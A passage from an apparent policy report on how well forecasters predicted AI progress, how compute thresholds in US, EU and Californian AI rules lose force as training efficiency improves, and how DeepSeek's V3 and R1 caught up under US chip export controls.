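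A wrong indicator explains this case best. The 2024 study measured pre-training efficiency, as intended, but that was a poor guide to how soon followers would catch up, because they could also use post-training and distillation. The Navy's 75-foot rule had the same weakness. The fit is imperfect because the catch-up rate is itself uncertain, and there is no evidence here that a particular government decision relied on the lower figure. Noise also contributed, since estimates near 3 and near 60 circulated together and both had serious weaknesses. Fixed expectations may help explain why figures near 3 remained common, although researchers published wide intervals and Ho moved to a higher estimate. Concealment played a part because commercial secrecy hid useful data on compute, but nobody appears to have faked evidence. Laboratories knew their own figures and outsiders did not, which resembles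 divided information, but it is unclear whether pooling those figures would have settled the rate. Researchers published high estimates, so there is no sign of reluctance to warn. This is also not a clear case of warning without response, since most of these estimates were forecasts addressed to no particular official.

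## Forecasting tournaments on AI since 2021

Since 2021, several organisations have asked people to make numerical forecasts of AI progress and have then scored the answers. This has left a clearer record of what forecasters believed than historians have for the Soviet bomb, where they have had to piece together analysts' views from memoranda. Entrants usually assign probabilities to the possible results, and the scoring rule gives them the best score, on average, when they report the probabilities they actually believe. If entrants judge their own uncertainty well, only about one result in ten should fall outside their 90 per cent ranges.

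### A maths test, forecast a year ahead

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters compete for money. They predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes.

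On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, the best score in 2021 was 6.9 per cent. Forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022, and the result was 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1 per cent, and the result was about 68 per cent. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that both results lay in the far tails of the forecasts. Steinhardt had thought the forecasters too bold for expecting a MATH score above 50 per cent by 2025. He suspects that most researchers in the field would have done worse.

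Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which explains part of the MMLU error but little of the MATH error. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record that worked without this limit. Samotsvety estimated about a one in four chance that the MATH score for 2026 would be 50.3 per cent or more.

Luck also affected how accurate the forecasts looked. The record result came from Minerva, a Google model, on the day the question closed. Had it come a day later, the best score would still have been about 7 per cent, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. A single date is a poor test of forecasts when progress comes in jumps. Even so, Minerva reached roughly the level that the forecasters had expected in 2025, three years early.

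Some forecasters did better in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts, listing the likely sources of improvement and how much each might add. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6 per cent, a little below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was a little above his median for that benchmark. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, ranks his own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about equal, with Hypermind last. Hypermind's range contained the MATH result but again missed the MMLU result by a wide margin. Its MMLU median was 72.5 per cent at a time when Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2. One entrant suggested that Hypermind had anchored uninformed forecasters by displaying the current score beside the question.

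By January 2025 the best MATH score was 94.8 per cent, and Metaculus resolved Barnett's question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) at that figure.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on earlier questions, 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Participants forecast alone and then debated in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons.

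The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the first 38 questions whose answers became known. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI systems later did.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
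| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Progress in language models drove all four results, so they amount to fewer than four separate surprises. Still, according to Steinhardt, the superforecasters' first-round forecasts gave only a 5 per cent chance that the best MATH score would pass 55 per cent by 2024. Minerva had already reached 50 per cent that summer, but many of them had not taken this published result into account. They raised their forecasts in the final round.

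One person who entered both contests later said he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. OpenAI's confidentiality rules thus kept his knowledge out of the contest's forecasts.

### What forecasters had to say about training costs

Few questions in these contests were about the cost of training. Steinhardt's contest had two about how much compute different countries and organisations would use, and he left them out of the published scoring. On one of them, the crowd expected the largest Chinese experiments to use more compute than the largest American ones by 2025. Three of the XPT's 172 questions covered the price of computing, the most anyone would spend on compute for one AI experiment, and training efficiency. The efficiency question was how much less compute it would take to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that Hernandez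 and Brown had studied.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the answers with the figures Epoch AI used in a 2023 model of AI timelines. Both are shown below, converted into g.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in efficiency, g | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 4.5 |
| Spending on the largest training run | $35 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2023 |
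| Yearly growth in that spending | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% | 34% to 91% |

The ranges are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI's are 80 per cent intervals, while the others run from the typical participant's 5th percentile to the typical participant's 95th. About a third of the experts in the tournament worked in fields other than AI or existential risk. Epoch AI's efficiency figure also covers language models, and could draw on research that appeared after the tournament closed.

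Even so, the efficiency forecasts were low for the question asked. Hernandez and Brown had reported a 44-fold gain over seven years, or about 1.7 times a year. The experts' most optimistic figure only continued that trend, and the superforecasters' fell short of it. One team wrote that such a rate "is often very hard to sustain" and usually reverts to the mean. Another noticed that nobody had submitted an entry to OpenAI's public table of efficiency records, and thought researchers might have lost interest. Researchers had moved on to language models, where efficiency was improving quickly but the table did not record the gains.

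GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had already cost far more to train than the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024. The forecasts of growth from 2024 to 2050 are easier to defend, because spending that started at $60 million and grew by 91 per cent a year would pass $1,000 trillion by 2050, several times what the world produces annually. Forecasters were right that spending growth must slow at some point. But the experts' forecasts for spending in 2030 began well above the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, which moved them further from the recent trend. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* disregards the XPT's spending forecasts altogether because the nearer-term ones looked so wrong.

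Errors in these inputs can shift a long forecast by decades. Epoch AI's model, run with Epoch's own figures, gave a median arrival date of 2036 for transformative AI, meaning AI that sharply accelerates economic growth. The experts' figures gave 2052, and the superforecasters' gave 2065. Spending growth made the most difference, closely followed by efficiency.

None of these questions covered how long a follower would take to match a leader, or how far open-weight models would trail closed ones. Organisers mostly asked forecasters to predict the best score anyone could reach, which measures the leader's performance. Even perfect forecasts would have given a government very little idea of when a poorer laboratory or a rival state would have the same ability.

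By 2026, forecasters were estimating when other models would match Anthropic's. In April, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that watches for large-scale risks, expected an open model to match Anthropic's Mythos around 15 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range from May 2026 to May 2028. They later gave a 73 per cent chance that a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Fable by March 2027. A reader asked how the two forecasts fitted together and whether they used the same threshold. There are still too few of these questions, and their definitions shift too much, to tell whether anyone can forecast the spread of AI capabilities well.

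### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy answer new questions roughly every month. Superforecasters and members of the public have answered some of the same questions. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several of these forecasts with what happened. Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the panel in August 2025, also scored his own answers.

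| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd 23%, the averages for all groups well below | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most said 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
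| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | Most said 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. The comparison is less precise for the leaders than for the panel because executives make loose public statements and Todd chose which to count. But the errors on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large to depend on the choice of method. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 per cent in 2030, and they were nearly that high more than three years early.

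Forecasters were furthest off on unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent, partly because he expected problems that need a new idea to be much harder for AI than hard problems with known answers.

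An informal survey came closer on some questions. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected answers from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. They expected 60 per cent on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, but the result was 72.6. They expected 62 per cent on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but the result was 82.

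These respondents had some help, because while the survey was open OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 per cent to 24 per cent. But Todd had the same information and more in August 2025, and his forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than theirs for the end of 2025. People who answer a survey about AI out of interest may expect faster progress than a recruited panel does, which would have made their 2025 forecasts more accurate whether or not they understood the technology better.

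Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025, but keeping up was still hard. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits forecasts its author made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks already looked clearly too low.

### Where forecasters expected too much

The same people were too optimistic about other technologies. In the XPT, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

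The experts were therefore more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. This suggests that specialists tend to be optimistic about their own fields, which makes them look well informed when progress speeds up. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, and the institute found no significant difference.

Steinhardt's forecasters predicted that image classifiers would reach 70.4 per cent accuracy on pictures altered to deceive them, but progress was somewhat slower. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, also overestimated the pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's creators, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they revised to about 75 per cent in July 2026. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low,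 however. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Most forecasters also expected AI to have little visible effect on national output or employment by 2026, and Todd counts that as correct. A government that dismissed AI forecasts as always too low would have been wrong about both robustness and the economy.

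### Why the capability forecasts were low

Superforecasters earn their records by resisting excitement, which works in most fields. Over the XPT's 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a program that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that move slowly. The same habit leads to larger errors in a field where the trend is steep. The teams that expected efficiency gains to revert to the mean were applying a sensible general rule. Todd made a similar choice in early 2025. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he placed many of his forecasts about halfway between the older trend and the faster one.

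Todd also blames a misreading of test scores. If the underlying improvement is steady, a low score grows by a constant factor, so a rise from 2 per cent to 4 is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. More exactly, the odds of a correct answer, s/(1 − s) for a score s, multiply by the same factor in each period. The rise forecast in 2021, from 6.9 per cent to 12.7, would have roughly doubled the odds, which is already faster than most straight lines would allow. The actual rise, to 50.3 per cent, multiplied them by almost 14. The forecasters had therefore allowed for accelerating scores but underestimated how large an improvement Minerva would bring.

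Forecasters who tracked only one input to AI progress could miss the combined effect of several growing at once. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra's forecast came close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when the rate was 200 per cent. It estimates that compute grew 3.6 times a year and that effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, grew 10.7 times a year. At Cotra's rate for algorithms, effective compute would grow only about 4.7 times a year, and after five years the estimate would be about 60 times too low.

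Some XPT teams also erred by arguing that cheaper chips and better algorithms would reduce what developers spent on a training run. Getting more performance per dollar may give a laboratory a reason to spend more, and the leading laboratories did spend more. Other teams expected a shortage of text to hold models back, and one wondered whether the recent spending had been "just researchers showing off".

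Weak incentives explain much less. The institute could not wait for outcomes after 2030, so for those years it rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Hadshar notes that those who did this well tended to expect slower progress, and that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small group who often talk. This scoring method could have pulled the forecasts for 2050 towards a shared view. It cannot explain the forecasts on Steinhardt's MATH question, which offered cash and would be resolved within a year, but still produced one of the largest errors.

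The choice of benchmarks matters more in explaining why forecasters underestimated progress. Researchers design new tests to be hard for existing models, so scores start low and people then work to raise them. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Forecasters could have checked how scores usually changed after earlier tests were published. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score rose from 7.3 per cent to 49 per cent within a year of publication. But the choice of benchmarks is not a full explanation, because forecasters also underestimated company revenue, which nobody selects for its difficulty.

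Two of the seven explanations, warning without response and reluctance to warn, cannot apply to public forecasters in their usual form. These forecasts had no recipient with authority to act on them, and the forecasters had no superior to placate. The organisers were paying for honest odds, although rewarding people for predicting their peers may have had a similar effect to reluctance on the longest questions. Fixed expectations best explain the errors. XPT teams saw a steep trend in efficiency and assumed that it would flatten. Superforecasters put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75 per cent when their own inputs implied about 35 per cent in Cotra's model, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. They may have had good reasons to distrust the model, and Steinhardt's second round shows that expectations could change within a year. The record contains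 little about diffusion because organisers used the wrong indicators. They asked for the best score and measured efficiency by a table that had fallen out of use. Concealment and divided information played a smaller part. OpenAI kept GPT-4's results private, but forecasters also missed Minerva's, which were public. Noise may have mattered in early 2025, when a slow trend and a fast one both looked plausible, but noise alone would not put nearly all the large errors on the same side.

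## Compute thresholds in AI law

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law or rule applies to an AI model. Anyone who sets a threshold to guard against dangerous abilities is predicting that models trained with less compute will not have them, at least until someone revises the figure. The US government, the European Union and California adopted four rules with compute thresholds between October 2023 and September 2025.

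| Rule | Threshold | What it demanded | Provision for updating | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers had to report training plans, security measures and safety tests | The Commerce Department had to set its own conditions and revise them regularly | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
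| EU AI Act, in force from August 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | Developers must evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect against theft | The European Commission must amend the figure when necessary | Enforcement began in August 2026 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Exporters needed a licence to send the parameters of closed models to many countries | It exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model | The Commerce Department announced its end in May 2025 |
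| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers must publish safety information and report critical incidents | A state department must recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027 | It took effect in January 2026 |

The two federal rules ended because a new administration opposed them, before either had lasted long enough to test its forecast. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) states that, as of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP.

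### Why lawmakers chose compute

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using it. Developers budget for large runs in advance, so they can estimate compute before training starts, while capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test. A cloud company can check the compute figure without seeing the model's design or data. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it will usually get a weaker model. A developer can evade an official capability test more easily, by training the model to do badly on it.

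Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, and for one of 10^25 about $7 million, so a high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups.

The link between compute and danger is much weaker, because the harm from a model's abilities depends on who uses them and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

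Compute thresholds are even cruder for specialised models. AlphaFold used about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold that the American order set for biology. Heim and Koessler doubt that thresholds suit such tools at all, because data quality matters more and many more developers can afford the compute.

### How a fixed threshold decays

The drafters knew that efficiency would improve. The preamble to the EU Act describes 10^25 as an initial threshold and provides for changes to reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The figures in the American order (Federal Register, 2023) applied only until the Commerce Department defined better ones, which it had to update "as needed on a regular basis". Heim and Koessler thought officials should reconsider the American threshold at least every couple of months.

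Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, the compute needed to reach that ability falls to 10^26/3^2, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, after two years. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, it falls to 10^26/10^2, or 10^24 FLOP. The costs in the table assume Heim and Koessler's price for computing and no further fall in chip prices.

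| Yearly gain, g | Compute needed after two years | Cost of that compute | Time until the ability needs less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | $17.5 million | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $7.8 million | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 10^24 | $0.7 million | 1 year |

If an ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, any improvement in training efficiency will bring the compute it needs below a 10^26 threshold. That compute will stay above the EU's threshold of 10^25 for just over two years if efficiency improves threefold a year, the commonly cited rate, but for only one year if it improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess.

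The American order also had a threshold for computing clusters, which would have become less effective over time too. Owners had to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under twelve days. After two years of tenfold annual gains in training efficiency, a cluster one hundredth that size could train an equally capable model in the same time, and its owner would not have had to report it.

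Lowering a compute threshold can keep it matched to a fixed ability, but not to the largest training runs, which grow by four to five times a year. To follow the largest models, a threshold of 10^25 should rise to between 1.6 and 2.5 × 10^26 after two years. Following a fixed ability would mean lowering it to between 10^23 and 1.1 × 10^24 over the same period. These targets are at least 140 times apart, so one number cannot serve both purposes.

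Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that lowering a compute threshold helps it keep up with a given ability, but also brings in start-ups and academics, leaving regulators with far more developers to oversee. They also found the EU's mention of "hardware efficiency" ambiguous. Cheaper chips let more developers reach the threshold but do not change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do.

### Europe's unrevised number

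By 2025, large numbers of models had probably passed the EU's compute threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, according to Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, which reported his remarks, pointed out that the number of models over the threshold was a reason to raise it, while DeepSeek's lower compute use was a reason to lower it.

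Most of the advice the Commission received was to raise the 10^25 FLOP threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. On aggressive projections, hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP by 2026, more than regulators could examine properly. Erben and colleagues wanted the threshold to cover only the ten or twenty most advanced models. They thought regulators should deal with the spread of older capabilities by other means and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

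This advice assumed that training compute was still growing faster than efficiency. Erben and colleagues warned that if efficiency began to grow faster, regulators might have to lower the threshold and would then need extra rules to avoid covering old models. Epoch AI's best guess, published in 2026, is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would be faster than compute, but the range around the guess is wide enough that compute could still be growing faster. Erben and colleagues admitted that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

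France and Germany also pressed for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), apparently with the original threshold still in place.

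Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing what the Act calls systemic risk, based on its abilities, number of users and other criteria. A developer above the threshold can try to show that its model poses no such risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The power to designate models below the threshold is the Act's main way of dealing with cheaper training, but officials can use it only on models they have noticed.

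### Compute that the thresholds miss

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, weakens a compute threshold even when training methods do not improve. The developer benefits from the compute used to train the stronger model but does not have to count it. The EU's definition includes compute spent on generating synthetic data, so it may cover the compute used to produce those outputs, but that is usually small compared with the compute used to train the stronger model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a smaller variant of a large model still counts as a general-purpose model if the large one did. This determines only whether the Act's basic duties apply, not whether the variant poses systemic risk.

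Post-training causes a similar difficulty. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning typically added about 1 per cent to total training compute. Yet they cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. On those figures, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could allow for this by setting the threshold about ten times lower. They did not expect post-training to let a small model outperform one pre-trained with far more compute.

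A training-compute threshold also excludes the extra computing that reasoning models use each time they run. Erben and colleagues give this as one reason the link between training compute and ability has weakened since OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

Running a model is also much harder to police than training one. According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments could still watch large clusters, which would be a partial safeguard because a model might have to run for so long to become dangerous that only a large cluster could manage it.

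### A filter for the frontier

Defenders of thresholds reply that critics misunderstand what thresholds are for. Heim and Koessler describe a compute threshold as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer study, with precautions then based on tests of those models. Other laws also use thresholds that are not meant to mark the exact point at which harm begins. American environmental officials start a full risk assessment only when a pollutant passes a set concentration, and the EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

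Pilz and colleagues also argue that if the developers that spend the most usually encounter a dangerous ability first, supervising them will deal with the most severe risks, "at least for a time". A compute threshold set at the frontier then gives a government its earliest view of what smaller developers will be able to do later. The decay in the table hardly matters for that purpose, because the threshold will already have covered the first models with the ability.

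This defence works well for the American order, which mainly required reports. It is weaker for the EU Act, which presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk and requires its developer to reduce that risk. Heim and Koessler hoped that codes of practice would tie those duties to test results. The defence also doesn't cover companies that later reproduce a dangerous ability. California's law places its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company that does this two years later may fall below both the revenue limit and the compute threshold.

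A better measure would have to account for efficiency, as effective compute does in principle. But Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using it because researchers disagree about how to measure it and companies can be sure of the result only after training. The US government has since tried judging models' abilities directly. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Cheaper training does not make this standard obsolete, but developers take part voluntarily, the order rules out any licensing requirement, and officials learn about a model only once there is something to test.

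### Could cheaper training end compute-based control?

*The Closing Window* considers an international ban on training above a set amount of compute, with inspectors monitoring every large cluster. This would be much stricter than any of the four rules. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit as training became more efficient, and the ban would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

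An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can perform at most about 10^22 FLOP in a year, by Heim and Koessler's figures. If a dangerous ability needs 10^26 FLOP today, the requirement must fall 10,000-fold before one such chip could meet it in a year. That would take about eight years if the requirement fell 3-fold each year, and about four if it fell 10-fold. Both estimates may be too short, because a single chip may not have enough memory for a large model, and Gundlach and colleagues found much smaller reductions in compute for small training runs. But the ban would fail well before then, since a few hundred unmonitored chips would be enough to meet the requirement.

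*The Closing Window* describes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and concludes that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would also have to restrict some research. Restricting research is a lot to ask, and the paper acknowledges that enforcement across borders would be difficult. The argument is persuasive about bans, which must stop every developer, but much weaker against reporting rules like California's, which can still be useful if they reveal what the largest developers are doing.

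Of the seven explanations, a wrong indicator fits this case best. Training compute identified the largest projects, but a follower could gain the same ability with compute below the threshold, as the Commission acknowledged after DeepSeek. The drafters had less excuse than the US Navy with its 75-foot rule, because they expected their figure to go out of date. Warning without response partly fits the EU, where the Commission had clear advice and the power to act but left the threshold unchanged. But most of that advice was about having too many models to supervise, and little was about followers who needed less compute. Fixed expectations fit poorly, since the drafters planned for efficiency gains, although Heim and Koessler did expect the measure to weaken gradually. Noise may have contributed, because estimates of efficiency varied too widely to give regulators an agreed rate for adjusting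 a threshold. Developers' secrecy about compute resembles both concealment and divided information, but the weakness of a fixed threshold was public knowledge. There is also no sign of reluctance to warn, since the critics, including the Commission's own advisers, published their views.

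## DeepSeek V3 and R1, December 2024 to January 2025

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model trained with about a third of the compute at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* rates V3 level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and R1 level with OpenAI's o1, at a small fraction of the price. A week after R1's release, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in a day. People had held different expectations about when a rival would catch up, how much it would cost and which country would do it.

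### Chip controls as a forecast

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, conventional wisdom held that the United States had a decisive advantage in language models, partly because its companies could afford enormous amounts of computing. The controls were meant to preserve that advantage, so they relied on a forecast that a rival without the best chips would build weaker models or build them much later.

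Nvidia designed the H800, a slowed version of its H100, to comply with the 2022 export controls, and Chinese companies could buy it until Washington tightened the controls a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. *DeepSeek Debates*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes the size of DeepSeek's cluster to this delay. V3 is therefore poor evidence of what would have happened if the controls had covered the H800 from the start. But by October 2023 American officials had judged the chip too capable to sell to China, so they had reason to ask what its buyers would do with it.

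Even controls without a gap would have caused only a limited delay. Mok reports that DeepSeek acknowledged a fourfold disadvantage in compute. A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute can match the leader's result after ln(4)/ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which training efficiency improves each year. The delay is 15 months if efficiency triples each year and 7 months if it improves tenfold.

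OpenAI had given the government a similar estimate of its lead. Katrina Mulligan, who worked on the company's ties with military and intelligence officials, told a conference in June 2025 that her team had briefed senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The Washington Times (2025) reports that OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition, and that DeepSeek caught up five months later. Counting back five months from R1's release puts the briefing around August 2024.

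The estimate was right about the date, but Mulligan said the first laboratory to reproduce OpenAI's advance "was not a U.S. lab; it was a Chinese lab", which OpenAI had not expected. She was recalling the briefing most of a year later, and officials may remember it differently. By her account, officials learned how long the lead would last but not who was likely to end it, and an American competitor would have called for very different preparations.

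Some in Washington doubted that China was far behind. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, studied China's efforts and made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for human-level AI its top recommendation. Steinhardt's forecasters had expected China to be running the largest experiments by 2025. That was the wrong reason to worry, because DeepSeek caught up using less compute.

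### What anyone could have read

Liang Wenfeng, who ran a hedge fund called High-Flyer, began collecting thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 and founded DeepSeek two years later. According to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, Chinese media were already publishing glowing profiles of the company in 2023 that described its plans for human-level AI and its 1,950-square-metre office. SemiAnalysis wrote about DeepSeek's abilities several times. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot in the autumn of 2024.

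In mid-2024 DeepSeek released V2 and set off a price war with much larger Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July Liang told the Chinese news site 36Kr that China's AI would not follow others forever. Most Chinese companies were adapting existing open models such as Meta's Llama, but Liang wanted new designs that suited a country short of advanced chips.

V2 was the best of these clues because it already had the main features of V3's design. DeepSeek had published them, so a specialist could have roughly estimated the cost of a larger version. The other clues look stronger now than they would have at the time. For example, The Cipher Brief suggests that analysts could have started from Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, which offers AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing. But that subsidy would have pointed them to every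 AI developer in the city. The Cipher Brief concedes that it has hindsight and that some readers will compare the task to finding a needle in a haystack.

### Where the savings came from

The most important method described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is the mixture of experts. An ordinary transformer uses all its parameters on every token, which is a word or part of one. V3 divides much of the network into small sub-networks, called experts. For each token, it scores the experts and uses those with the highest scores, along with a few that it always uses. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on any one token. A model that used all 671 billion on the same text would have needed about 18 times as much compute, though it would probably also have been more capable.

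Mixture-of-experts models are hard to train because they tend to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others idle. Developers usually penalise uneven use, but a heavy penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead added a small correction to each expert's score. After each training step, they lowered it for experts that had received too many tokens and raised it for those that had received too few. The correction affects which experts a token goes to, but not how much weight their outputs receive.

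The second method compresses the data used in attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. When generating text, a transformer normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for all the earlier tokens, and in a long text these fill the chip's memory. V3 stores a much shorter summary and reconstructs the keys and values from it. This reduces the cost of running the model much more than the cost of training it.

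DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where developers usually use 16-bit ones. This is faster and takes less memory, but rounding errors can accumulate. The engineers describe V3 as the first demonstration that the method works on an extremely large model. They also scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while they calculated. Otherwise, chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for one another.

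Low-precision arithmetic and better scheduling reduce the chip-hours each operation takes. They don't reduce training compute, because an 8-bit multiplication still counts as an operation, so a FLOP count captures only part of what made V3 cheap. Langan Riekhof and Lin call this tailoring of software to particular chips "hardware-aware software". Programmers had known about it for decades but neglected it while computing power kept getting cheaper, and outside observers continued to assume that China would need better hardware.

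### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek estimated V3's cost by multiplying the total hours its H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training it to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
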